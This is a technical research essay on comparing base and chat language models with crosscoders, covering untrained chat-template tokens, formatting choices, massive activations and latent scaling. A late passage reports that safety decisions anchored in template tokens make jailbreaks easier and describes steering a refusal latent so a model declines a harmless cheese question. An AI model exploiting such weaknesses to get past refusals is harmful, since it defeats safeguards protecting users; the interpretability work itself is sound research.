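The clearest case is Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, a family of models that fill in masked text over several steps. Qin and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter base model's embeddings for the start-of-turn and end-of-turn markers are exactly zero. Nemotron started from Ministral 3, a family with a different chat format, and the two markers occupy vocabulary slots that Ministral uses for images and padding. Their embeddings become nonzero only during later instruction training. Because the two embeddings are identical, the base model can tell the start of a turn from its end only by context. Given a formatted prompt, it writes out the role labels as plain text and repeats them. It still answers mathematics questions, but its scores on code and instruction following drop sharply.

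A base model might also fail because it has never learned to follow instructions, whatever the markers look like. In one test that bears on this, the team added the weight changes from Ministral's instruction training to the Nemotron base model but left the two zero embeddings unchanged. With Nemotron's markers, 12 of 20 answers looped and the model scored 17.9 on a test of instruction following. With Ministral's markers, whose embeddings had received the update, only one answer looped and the score was 60.8. Twenty prompts is a small sample, but both runs used the same weights and questions, so the format must account for most of the gap.

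Qwen base models have similar trouble. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced "token-level gibberish" on chat-formatted prompts. Qin and colleagues saw a milder problem in DreamReasoner, a diffusion model built from Qwen3-8B-Base. The model's template contains thinking-section markers that the base model had never seen, and the model repeated these markers until it reached its length limit.

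Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem during model development. Poolside, which makes coding models, set the embeddings of its chat markers to random values before pretraining and left them unchanged until mid-training, the next stage. The smaller model, with 33.4 billion parameters, tolerated this. In the larger one, with 225.8 billion, the mismatch between these and the regular embeddings caused sudden jumps in the training signal and dead experts (sub-networks that no longer take part). Poolside fixed this by starting each marker at the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell its name, then training only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps. If untrained embeddings can disrupt training in a large model, researchers should not expect them to produce sensible activations in a diff.

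Minder and colleagues report that some template tokens have a "very different" embedding in Llama, unlike in Gemma. They most likely mean that the embedding differs between the base and chat versions. They replaced three of the tokens before training crosscoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Gemma is harder to judge. Minder and colleagues used its official template for both models. Kissane and colleagues avoided it in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* because they found that it "often breaks the base model". The two observations are compatible, since embeddings can be similar in both versions just because fine-tuning hardly changed them. The first bracket in the formula is then small, but the base model may still not have learned to use the marker.

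### Base models that have seen the markup

The problem should be smaller when pretraining included the markers. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the training text for some models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters contains short reflections, each preceded by a special token for the assistant role. These models had that token in their vocabulary throughout pretraining, so a diff against one of them would start from a trained embedding. But the token introduced a reflection during pretraining, and a chat model might use it for something else.

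Conversations or instructions in the pretraining data don't prove that a base model was trained on chat-template tokens, because developers can include such text without the markup. Poolside's smaller model had 1.4% "instruction-like" text in its pretraining mix, yet the embeddings of its chat markers did not change during that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a base model whose 100-billion-token mid-training stage included two sets of instruction data, making up 1.1% and 5.0% of that stage. That model has therefore been trained to follow instructions, but it may not have learned any particular marker.

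The name "base model" also doesn't tell us whether a model has been trained on chat-template tokens. Olmo 3 Base has already been through mid-training, whereas Poolside counts mid-training as part of what follows pretraining, and Laguna learns its chat format during that stage. A Laguna checkpoint from just before mid-training has random embeddings for the chat markers. One from just after has been trained on about 60 billion tokens of chat, reasoning and coding data and would be much better for a diff on formatted conversations, but the diff would not show what mid-training changed.

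A non-zero embedding does not prove that a marker was trained, because an untrained embedding can still hold its random initial values. A vocabulary slot can also change meaning within a model family. Qin and colleagues found two slots that stand for different tokens in Ministral's base and instruction-trained versions, so a sequence of token IDs that includes either slot would represent different text in each model.

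### Five ways to format the text

Researchers have to give the base model something, and each option has a cost.

| Format | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Official template for both models | Minder and colleagues, on Gemma | The base model may receive untrained markers |
| Plain labels for both | Kissane and co-workers, on Gemma | The chat model is outside its usual format |
| Template for the chat model only | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, on Qwen | The two models process different text |
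| Ordinary tokens in place of special ones | Minder and colleagues, on Llama | The substitutes have meanings of their own |
| Template positions left out | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, on single models | Real changes at those positions are lost |

With the official template, the chat model behaves as its developers intended, but the template may add extra text. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces a Llama 3.1 template that opens with a system message containing the model's knowledge cutoff and a date, and a Qwen2.5 template that identifies Alibaba Cloud as the model's creator. If a researcher keeps these defaults, the same sentences begin every conversation. The base model can process them because they are ordinary words, but they take up a fixed share of the corpus and influence everything after them.

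Kissane and co-workers put "User:" before each instruction and "Assistant:" before each reply, for both models. Transcripts in this style are common in a base model's training data, but the chat model has not learned to expect its instructions in this format, and the comparison can't detect changes that appear only at the special chat-template tokens. The team knew this and wasn't sure the choice was principled, since they suspected that some chat features fire more often on those tokens. Some differences related to turn-taking still appeared with the plain labels. One chat-only latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply, and one base-only latent seemed to fire as the assistant began to answer.

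They also considered using the template for the chat model alone, but decided against it because the two models would then have different prefixes. An activation depends on all the tokens before it, so even the same word at the same point of the conversation is no longer a fair comparison. If $T$ is the template prefix, $P$ the plain one and $x$ the message, the measured difference splits into two parts:

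$$h^{\text{chat}}(Tx) - h^{\text{base}}(Px) = \big[h^{\text{chat}}(Tx) - h^{\text{chat}}(Px)\big] + \big[h^{\text{chat}}(Px) - h^{\text{base}}(Px)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the template on the chat model alone. The second is the difference between the two models on identical text. Running each model once gives only the sum of the two. To separate them, a researcher also has to run the chat model on the plain version, which takes little compute.

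Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had the same problem when they compared what Qwen3-1.7B writes before and after chat training. They gave the chat model its template, but gave the base model the line "Answer the following question" and then the question. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers to introspective questions and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format, and suggest that showing the base model a few worked examples in a matching format would be cleaner.

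Minder and colleagues' substitution for Llama gives both models the same text and avoids the untrained markers. They made three replacements:

| Llama's special token | Replacement |
|---|---|
| marker that opens a role header | a blank line (two line breaks) |
| marker that closes a role header | four hash signs (####) |
| end-of-turn marker | four hash signs (####) |

Each replacement is a single token, so every later token keeps its position. But two different markers become the same token. Both substitutes are also common in formatted writing, where hash signs introduce headings and blank lines separate paragraphs, so a long reply with headings could contain the same tokens as the template. The chat model also loses the markers it learned in training, as it does with plain labels.

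The method still worked on this text. Minder and colleagues used the BatchTopK design and found 97 chat-only latents for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 134 for Gemma 2 2B. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from these counts whether the missing markers lowered the Llama numbers.

Leaving out template positions means running the full conversation through the model and then discarding the activations at the markers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen similarly include the template in the input when they look for latents in a single chat model, but average only over the positions of the reply. In a diff, this removes the most suspect activations from the average, but the markers still influence later tokens because the base model processes them before the message.

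A comparison that drops the template tokens would also miss much of what chat training did to Gemma. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens only. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested.

If the base model handles the markers, the official template seems the best choice because people use the chat model in that format. If the base model breaks on them, plain labels or substitutes are safer, but the researcher will miss changes that depend on the real markers. Giving each model its own format is the hardest option to defend unless the researcher also does the extra run.

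### Why researchers leave out the first token

Many model developers begin every input with a start-of-text marker, often called BOS (beginning of sequence). Both models have usually been trained on this token, unlike the turn markers. Researchers exclude it because its activation is abnormally large. Kissane and co-workers did so because they worried that such a large activation would destabilise training or waste the crosscoder's capacity.

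The size has to do with attention. At each position, an attention head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. Many networks put the spare weight on a fixed position, usually the first, and a few values in the activation there, called massive activations, become enormous.

The earlier formula for the gain from a latent, $G = p\,a^2$, shows why a single token can matter so much. Suppose each sequence has 1,024 tokens and the first activation is 100 times as long as a typical one. Its squared length is then 10,000 times the typical value, so this one token contributes about ten times as much to the average squared length as the other 1,023 tokens combined. A dictionary that minimises squared error will therefore use latents to reconstruct it. In a left-to-right model, however, the first activation depends only on the first token, so it is the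 same in every document that starts with the same marker. Excluding it loses at most one constant difference between the models.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the damage in ten models. They trained SAEs on middle-layer activations from Wikipedia text, several times per model with different random starting points. Between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction. One latent could represent that direction, but the dictionaries used 38 to 106, and each training run produced a different set. These latents made up about 1% of the dictionary, but in the worst-affected models they dominated the list of latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 latents on that list had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at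 random.

Massive activations also flatter the usual quality score. If a fraction $w_1$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the dictionary reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{share of the remaining variance left unexplained}}{\text{share of all variance left unexplained}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of all variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The first figure alone would make the SAEs look nearly perfect.

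Dropping the first token helps in some models but not in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share remained at 99.7%, so the large activations must occur at other positions too. Gemma 2 2B is less affected. Its dominant direction accounts for 78% of the variance, and 87% of the top 50 latents had a match in another run.

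Qwen's chat template creates another problem. It has no start-of-text marker, so every conversation begins with the start-of-turn marker. Dropping the first position therefore removes a template token from every conversation but an ordinary word from every web page.

Delisle and Tan remove the direction instead of the token. They subtract each activation's component along it, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9%.

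They tested SAEs on single models, so a crosscoder might behave differently. The problem barely affected SAEs that penalize latent strength, as the original crosscoder does. At least 95% of their top latents had a match in another run, compared with 62% for BatchTopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and 33% on Qwen2.5 7B. Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK for crosscoders because it produces fewer false chat-only latents. Anyone who follows that advice, particularly on Qwen, should probably deal with the massive activations first.

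## Why do many chat-specific latents fire on template tokens, and are they real findings?

When Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, about 40% of the chat-only latents in their better crosscoder fired mainly on template tokens. That is far more than the frequency of these tokens would suggest, since they made up only 1.25% of the half-web, half-chat corpus in the earlier example with 400-token exchanges. Chat training may have given these positions a special function, such as storing a summary of what the user wants. Or the base model may process template tokens so differently that concepts it already has look new there.

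The evidence mostly supports the first explanation. The chat model seems to use what these latents represent, and much of what shapes its replies is present at the template tokens. It is much less clear that the base model lacks the concepts. A third possibility is that the training method creates spurious chat-only latents regardless of the text.

### Chat-only latents that the training method invents

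Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the output of layer 13 of 26. Both had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and both used the same 100 million tokens of web pages and chatbot conversations. One had the original penalty on latent strength, known as an L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK. The results look as if they came from different pairs of models:

| Label | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
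|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The text and the models were the same, so neither can account for the 3,000 extra chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues trace most of them to two faults in the L1 penalty, which they call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

Complete Shrinkage happens when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose its strength is 10 in the chat model and 4 in the base model whenever it occurs. As in the earlier calculation for a refusal latent, the penalty reduces each contribution by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 8$, the contribution falls to 6 in the chat model and to 0 in the base model. The latent then counts as chat-only, even though the base model has the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength. The missing contribution becomes part of the crosscoder's error for the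 base model.

Latent Decoupling happens when the crosscoder describes one shared concept with separate latents. Take a shared latent that fires with strength $\alpha$, and replace it with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together with the same strength. The penalty is the same either way:

$$\alpha\big(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|\big) = \alpha\big(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+0\big)+\alpha\big(0+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

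The reconstruction is the same too, so the L1 penalty does not favor the shared latent over the pair. BatchTopK does favor it, because it limits how many latents can be active, and the pair counts as two latents instead of one. BatchTopK also does not penalize the length of a direction, so it does not push a short base direction to zero.

In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly matching directions (cosine similarity above 0.9). They found no such pairs in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In 60% of the 109 pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so not all of the pairs were simple duplicates. Minder and colleagues suggest that both models represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different occasions. This could also be true of concepts that appear at template tokens.

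### How latent scaling finds the false ones

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They keep a latent's firing strengths $f(x_i)$ and its chat direction $d$ fixed, and look for the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the activations of a model $M$, which is either the base or the chat model:

$$\beta^{M} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f(x_i)\,d - h^{M}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

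Expanding the square gives a quadratic in $\beta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$\beta^{M} = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,\big(h^{M}(x_i)\cdot d\big)}{\|d\|^2\sum_i f(x_i)^2}.$$

The numerator is large if the model's activations point along $d$ on the tokens where the latent fires. A concept that the base model lacks should have $\beta^{\text{base}}$ near zero. In practice it can be somewhat higher, because directions for different concepts overlap. The test therefore uses a ratio:

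$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 indicates that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates that both models have the concept to the same degree.

A high ratio doesn't show which fault caused it, so the team also calculates two variants. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ replaces each activation with what is left after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high under Complete Shrinkage, because the crosscoder leaves the concept out when it reconstructs the base model's activations. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ replaces each activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction, and is high under Latent Decoupling, because other latents supply the concept. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5.

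In the shrinkage example, the error ratio is $4/10 = 0.4$, so the latent fails. Minder and colleagues ran the test on five pairs of models and counted a latent as false when its ratio was above 0.6:

| Models compared | Latents labelled new, L1 | False | Latents labelled new, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
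| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A small reasoning model before and after more training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

BatchTopK labels fewer latents as new, but it finds more that are specific to the further-trained model. For Gemma's base and chat versions, 301 of its latents had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. The 134 latents that passed the relative decoder norm test are not a complete list, because the test strictly limits the length of the base direction. In the medical comparison, no BatchTopK latents passed this test, but 13 had a ratio below 0.2.

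Latent scaling also identifies latents that affect the chat model's predictions. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by how chat-specific they were and split them in half. They then repeated the earlier test on next-token predictions, adding only one half at a time to the base activations. With BatchTopK, the top half by relative decoder norm cut the KL divergence by 50% over the nine early reply tokens they scored, while the bottom half cut it by only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the bottom half by relative decoder norm did slightly better than the top half on those tokens. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half from BatchTopK.

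These faults do not depend on the chat template. The crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* had an L1 penalty and used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. When Minder and colleagues tested it, 17.7% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of those for shared latents. Its error ratios were even higher than those of Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder.

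In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, only one of the 134 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6, so faults in the loss can't explain why about 54 of them fire mainly on template tokens.

### The ratio depends on the mix of text

The formula for $\beta$ sums over every token in the corpus on which the latent fires. For the L1 crosscoder, that meant 50 million tokens from the training text. So $\nu$ is also an average over the text, and a latent can have a low $\nu$ without being specific to the chat model throughout it.

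Minder and colleagues explain the formula with a simplified case. The latent is either on or off, and the model's activation either contains the concept with strength $\alpha$ or doesn't contain it at all. Then

$$\beta = \alpha\cdot P(\text{concept present}\mid\text{latent active}).$$

Suppose 90% of a latent's activations are on template tokens and 10% are on ordinary text. The chat model represents the latent's concept in both places, but the base model represents it only in ordinary text.

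| Where the latent fires | Share of firings | $\beta^{\text{base}}$ | $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | 90% | 0 | $\alpha$ | 0 |
| Ordinary text | 10% | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | 1 |
| All text | 100% | $0.1\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | 0.1 |

In this made-up example, the ratio on ordinary text is 1, so the base model already has the concept and only its use on template tokens is new. Yet the overall ratio is 0.1, which looks like strong evidence for a new concept. The example shows only that an overall ratio can be misleading in this way.

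Real latents fire with varying strength, which makes the average less obvious. If $T$ stands for template tokens and $O$ for ordinary ones, the formula for $\beta$ splits exactly into

$$\beta = w_T\,\beta_T + w_O\,\beta_O,\qquad w_T = \frac{\sum_{i\in T} f(x_i)^2}{\sum_i f(x_i)^2},\qquad w_O = 1-w_T.$$

When the chat model's $\beta$ is the same on both kinds of token, $\nu$ is the same weighted average of $\nu_T$ and $\nu_O$. Each firing is weighted by its squared strength. If a latent had 27% of its firings on template tokens, and those firings were three times as strong as the others, template tokens would get 77% of the weight.

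The error and reconstruction ratios can also be split into contributions from template tokens and from other tokens. A latent that is entirely new on template tokens and entirely shared elsewhere would fall below the 0.5 limit if template tokens had more than half the weight, and below the 0.2 limit if they had more than four fifths.

The ratio can also change when neither model does. Suppose all the ordinary firings in the invented example come from web pages, and a researcher includes nine times as many web pages. For every 90 firings on template tokens, there are now 90 on ordinary text instead of 10, and $\nu$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The crosscoder hasn't changed either, because latent scaling can use text other than the crosscoder's training data.

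Minder and colleagues do report a link between template tokens and low ratios. In both of their crosscoders, most of the chat-only latents with low ratios fire predominantly on template tokens. They also describe 15 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder individually, including these nine:

| What the latent responds to | Firings on template tokens | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ |
|---|---|---|
| The model has just refused | 96.6% | 0.06 |
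| A request for a detailed answer | 93.3% | 0.08 |
| A joke | 68.3% | 0.28 |
| A request to rewrite something | 58.7% | 0.14 |
| A request for a summary | 49.7% | 0.20 |
| A personal question to the model | 27.5% | 0.43 |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27.0% | 0.22 |
| A request that leaves out necessary information | 24.8% | 0.38 |
| A false statement by the user | 16.0% | 0.33 |

Across all 15 latents, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.8. A straight-line fit gives a ratio of about 0.05 for a latent that fires only on template tokens and about 0.4 for one that never does. These estimates are rough, because the 15 are examples the team found interesting and because the share of firings ignores their strength, but they suggest that these concepts are partly present in the base model on ordinary tokens and almost absent on template tokens. The invented latent, with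 a ratio of 1 on ordinary text, is more extreme than any of the 15.

The line also compares different latents. Calculating $\nu$ for each latent separately on template tokens and ordinary tokens would answer the question much more directly.

### The same markers, different conversations

The latents in the table fire on the markers in some conversations but not others. A simple version of the confound, in which they fire only because the base model was never trained to use the markers, doesn't explain this, since such latents should fire on the markers in every conversation.

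The latent for detailed answers fires on template tokens 93% of the time. Minder and colleagues tested it with four requests for an apple cake recipe, all in the same template. Its maximum strength was 82 for a detailed recipe and 81 for a lengthy one, but 20 for a super short one and zero for one sentence. The latents for refusals are similarly selective. The one for harmful instructions reached 76 when the user asked how to build a bomb and stayed at zero when the user expressed dislike of French people. A latent for stereotypes stayed at zero for the bomb question and reached 48 for the remark about the French.

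These latents therefore represent something about the conversation, even though they fire on template tokens. But the base model might represent the same thing at other tokens. For instance, it could represent a request for detail at the word "detailed" and never carry that information to the template tokens, because pretraining didn't reward doing so. Chat training would then have changed where the model puts the information. That would be a real and probably important change, but it would be wrong to say that the chat model has a new concept for detailed requests.

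Minder and colleagues also tested whether the refusal latents affect what the chat model writes. They gave it the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" and added a latent's chat direction to the activations of the input, including the template tokens. With the latent for harmful instructions at its highest observed strength, the model declined to explain how to make cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes at five times its highest observed strength, the model warned against stereotypes before discussing cheese. In both cases, it eventually gave some information about making cheese.

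The chat model's later layers evidently respond to these directions as expected. The team steered only the chat model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same directions would have a similar effect in the base model.

### Putting the chat model's activations back at the template

Minder and colleagues also tested the template token positions themselves, rather than the latents. They ran the chat model on 512 conversations, but replaced its layer-13 activations with the base model's everywhere except at the template tokens. The chat model's remaining layers then made predictions from this mixture. If the template tokens hold little of what chat training changed, these predictions should have been almost as far from the unmodified chat model's as predictions made with base activations everywhere.

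The KL divergence from the unmodified chat model was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10 of each reply. The team left out the first token because the model predicts it from the last template token, where this experiment keeps the chat model's own activation. The divergence on the first token would therefore be close to zero whatever the result on later tokens.

This was at least as good as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, or 1,588 latents, to the base activations. That half had cut the early divergence by 50%, so the divergence with base activations everywhere must have been about 1 or higher. Adding the crosscoder's full estimate of the difference still did better, with a cut of 78%. Over full replies, restoring the template activations made a smaller proportional difference, because the untreated divergence there was less than a third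 of the early figure. (The models differ most at the start of a reply in any case.)

In a conversation with one question and one answer, Gemma's template adds only eight tokens before the reply. Activations at these eight positions therefore had about as much effect as 1,588 latents available at every position. By layer 13, a large part of what distinguishes the chat model's predictions must be accessible at those eight tokens.

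The team got broadly similar results on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat, so the effect doesn't depend on one set of conversations. But other models wrote the replies in that collection, which makes them less natural text for Gemma.

The experiment does not show why the template tokens matter. Restoring the chat model's activations at those tokens puts back its information, but it also removes the base model's activations. If the base activations there are unlike anything the chat model's later layers normally receive, removing them would improve the predictions by itself. Inserting the chat model's average activation for each template token, taken over many unrelated conversations, could separate the two effects. The average has the right general form but contains nothing about the current conversation. If it worked as well as the real activations, the improvement would come mostly from removing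 the base activations.

It would also help to restore eight ordinary tokens, such as the last eight of the user's message, since tokens just before the reply may matter because of their position, whether or not they are markers.

How serious this confound is for Gemma is uncertain, because its base model may or may not have learned to use the markers.

### Refusal in the chat model alone

Studies of chat models alone avoid this problem because there is no base model to distort the result. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what determines whether safety-trained models refuse a request. They looked at the template region, the fixed markup between the user's instruction and the start of the reply. In Gemma's format, this region has five tokens: the end-of-turn marker, a line break, the start-of-turn marker, the role name "model" and another line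 break.

Leong and colleagues suspected that models gather information about the request in this region and rely on it too heavily when deciding whether to comply. Their experiments confirmed this in a range of safety-trained models. They call the pattern template-anchored safety alignment and link it to jailbreaks, which are prompts or other manipulations that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. If the decision depends on information gathered in a few predictable places, an attack only needs to interfere with that information.

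An SAE trained only on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat suggests the same conclusion, because its main refusal latent also fired on template tokens.

So there is good reason to think that chat models use the template tokens for refusals, and that refusal latents found there are part of a working mechanism. It is less clear how far this extends to the other latents. Leong and colleagues studied safety decisions, while the latents from Gemma also cover jokes, summaries and answer length. The cake recipes suggest that something similar happens with these, but selective firing on a marker is weaker evidence than an experiment on what the model does with the information.

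Leong and colleagues also report that detaching safety mechanisms from the template region is a promising defence against jailbreaks. If that works, a model can refuse without depending so heavily on template tokens. Two chat models could then refuse the same requests even though the refusal latents found by a diff fire on different tokens in each model.

### Where training made the change

Even if the template tokens hold the information that determines a reply, chat training may not have made its changes there, because an activation at layer 13 depends on the computation in all earlier layers, including information that attention has brought in from previous tokens.

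Suppose chat training changes layer 5 so that the model recognises a request for dangerous instructions while processing the words of the request, and an attention head in layer 9, which training leaves unchanged, copies this information to the next turn marker. Comparing the base and chat models at layer 13 would show a large difference at the marker. Restoring the chat model's activation there would bring back the refusal, and a latent for dangerous requests would fire on the marker and pass latent scaling. All three results would be correct, but training would have changed only how layer 5 processes the words of the request.

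Minder and colleagues restored activations at a single layer, so their experiment shows where information was available by that layer but not where it came from. Repeating it at several earlier layers could show at which layer the template tokens begin to matter. If restoring the words of the message were more effective at layer 6 and restoring the template tokens more effective at layer 13, the information would probably have moved from the message to the template tokens between those layers.

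Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from one that the base model already had and the chat model uses in new places. Each latent has one firing strength for both models, so if the base model represents a concept at the word "detailed" and the chat model represents it at a turn marker, no single latent can describe both uses properly. The crosscoder may instead learn a separate chat-only latent for the marker. The latents that represented the same concept but fired in different contexts suggest that this happens, although that evidence comes from the L1 crosscoder.

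The firing strength itself depends on both models:

$$f_j(x) = \max\big(0,\ e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big),$$

where the vectors $e_j$ and the constant $b_j$ are learned. An unusual base activation at a marker can therefore help to make a latent fire, even if the latent adds almost nothing to the reconstruction of the base model. Looking only at where a chat-only latent fires doesn't show which model caused it to fire there.

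BatchTopK found only five base-only latents, which is weak evidence against the confound. If the base model had very strange activations at the markers, the crosscoder might need latents to reconstruct them that have no use in the chat model. But shared latents could reconstruct much of these strange activations, because they have a separate direction for each model. Gemma's chat activations are also generally larger than its base activations, which shifts latents towards the chat-only end of the scale and makes base-only labels rarer.

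### A crosscoder without the template

If the official template is responsible for many chat-only latents, a crosscoder trained without it should have fewer. The one from *Open Source Replication* does, with 1.6% of its latents chat-only against 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. (The count by Kissane and co-workers themselves was slightly lower, at about 225 latents.)

But the two crosscoders differ in more than format and size:

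| | Without the official template | With the official template |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Text | the Pile and LMSYS-Chat | FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat |
| Tokens | 400 million | 100 million |
| Active latents per token | 81 | about 100 |
| Chat-only latents | 265 | 3,176 |

Exclusive latents compete with shared ones for space, so the larger dictionary may give them a bigger share even if the formatting is the same. The Pile and FineWeb also contain different documents. About two thirds of the 3,176 latents are false, so the comparison is largely between two sets of artefacts. Counting only the latents that pass latent scaling would be more informative, but it wouldn't remove the effects of different dictionary sizes and texts.

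Even a perfectly controlled version would leave the main question open. Dropping the official template removes tokens that the base model may not have learned to use, but it also removes the tokens where the chat model normally gathers information. We would expect fewer chat-only latents under either explanation.

One chat-only latent in the smaller crosscoder seems to fire at the end of an instruction. In Kissane and co-workers' plain format, only ordinary text separates the instruction from the reply, and the base model has seen plenty of that. So a chat-only latent can form at this boundary without any unfamiliar markers, as one would expect if chat training gave the boundary a special role. But this is only a hint, since it rests on one latent that the team picked out because it looked interesting.

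A better comparison would keep the template but use a base model that has already been trained on its markers. Laguna's developers, for example, train its chat markers during mid-training, so the finished chat model could be compared with a checkpoint from just after that stage. If a large share of the chat-specific latents still fired on template tokens, untrained markers could not be the main reason. A small share would be harder to interpret, because mid-training might already have taught the model to store information at those tokens.

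## What happens when the text comes more naturally to one model than to the other?

Even if the base model has learned every marker in the chat template, the text between the markers can still be more typical for one model than the other. Web pages resemble pretraining text, so they are more typical for the base model than for a chat model, whose later training consisted largely of conversations. Assistant replies are more typical for the chat model. Stored chat logs are often atypical for both. For example, other chatbots wrote the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the wording differs somewhat from what either version of Gemma 2 2B would generate.

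A difference in activations may therefore partly reflect how unusual the text is for each model. Suppose chat training gave a model a direction that becomes more active whenever a reply doesn't read like one of its own. In LMSYS-Chat, this direction would be active in almost every reply, and a diff would probably list it among the largest changes. Listing it would be correct, since training created it, but in normal use the model writes its own replies, so the direction would stay near zero and have little effect on what people see.

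### How the writer of the text affects the comparison

Surprise has an exact meaning for a language model. It is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the chat model writes a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ by sampling from its own predictions, the base model's extra surprise over the whole reply is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{chat}}\Big[\sum_k \log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{chat}}\Big[\sum_k \mathrm{KL}_k\Big] \ge 0.$$

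Here $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is the KL divergence of the base model's predictions from the chat model's at token $k$. It is never negative, so replies from the chat model are on average more surprising to the base model than to the chat model, unless the two models make identical predictions. Likewise, text from the base model is on average more surprising to the chat model.

| Text | Which model finds it more surprising, on average |
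|---|---|
| Replies sampled from the chat model | the base model |
| Text sampled from the base model | the chat model |
| Web pages | probably the chat model |
| Stored replies from other chatbots | could be either, and both may find it unusual |

So no choice of writer is neutral. The formula describes predictions, and activations can differ even where predictions agree, so it doesn't show how much of an activation difference comes from surprise.

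### The same test on two kinds of reply

Minder and colleagues ran their test of next-token predictions on both kinds of conversation. The main version used 512 conversations in which Gemma's chat model wrote all the replies to user requests from a public collection of instructional dialogues. They then repeated the test on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat.

On both texts, the models differed far more at the start of a reply than over the whole reply, and latent scaling identified the latents that mattered most for the chat model's predictions. So these conclusions don't depend on whether Gemma wrote the replies.

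However, the swap changed the user requests as well as the replies, and the repeat covered only the crosscoder with the original L1 penalty. That crosscoder had also been trained partly on LMSYS-Chat. More importantly, both tests used a dictionary that was already trained, so they show the effect of changing the test text, not which latents would have formed if Gemma had written the training text.

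The crosscoders' training text contained no replies from Gemma's chat model, yet they closed more than half of the gap in predictions on such replies. This is some indirect evidence that much of what they learned from other chatbots' text carried over.

But the crosscoders also missed a lot. The team tried adding back only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full replies, this brought the predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than adding the crosscoder's estimate of the difference did. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the leftover part did less than half as well as the estimate. The crosscoders therefore captured the start of Gemma's replies much better than the rest. Unfamiliar training text is one possible reason, but later tokens also vary more in content, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

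### Why the models differ most at the start of a reply

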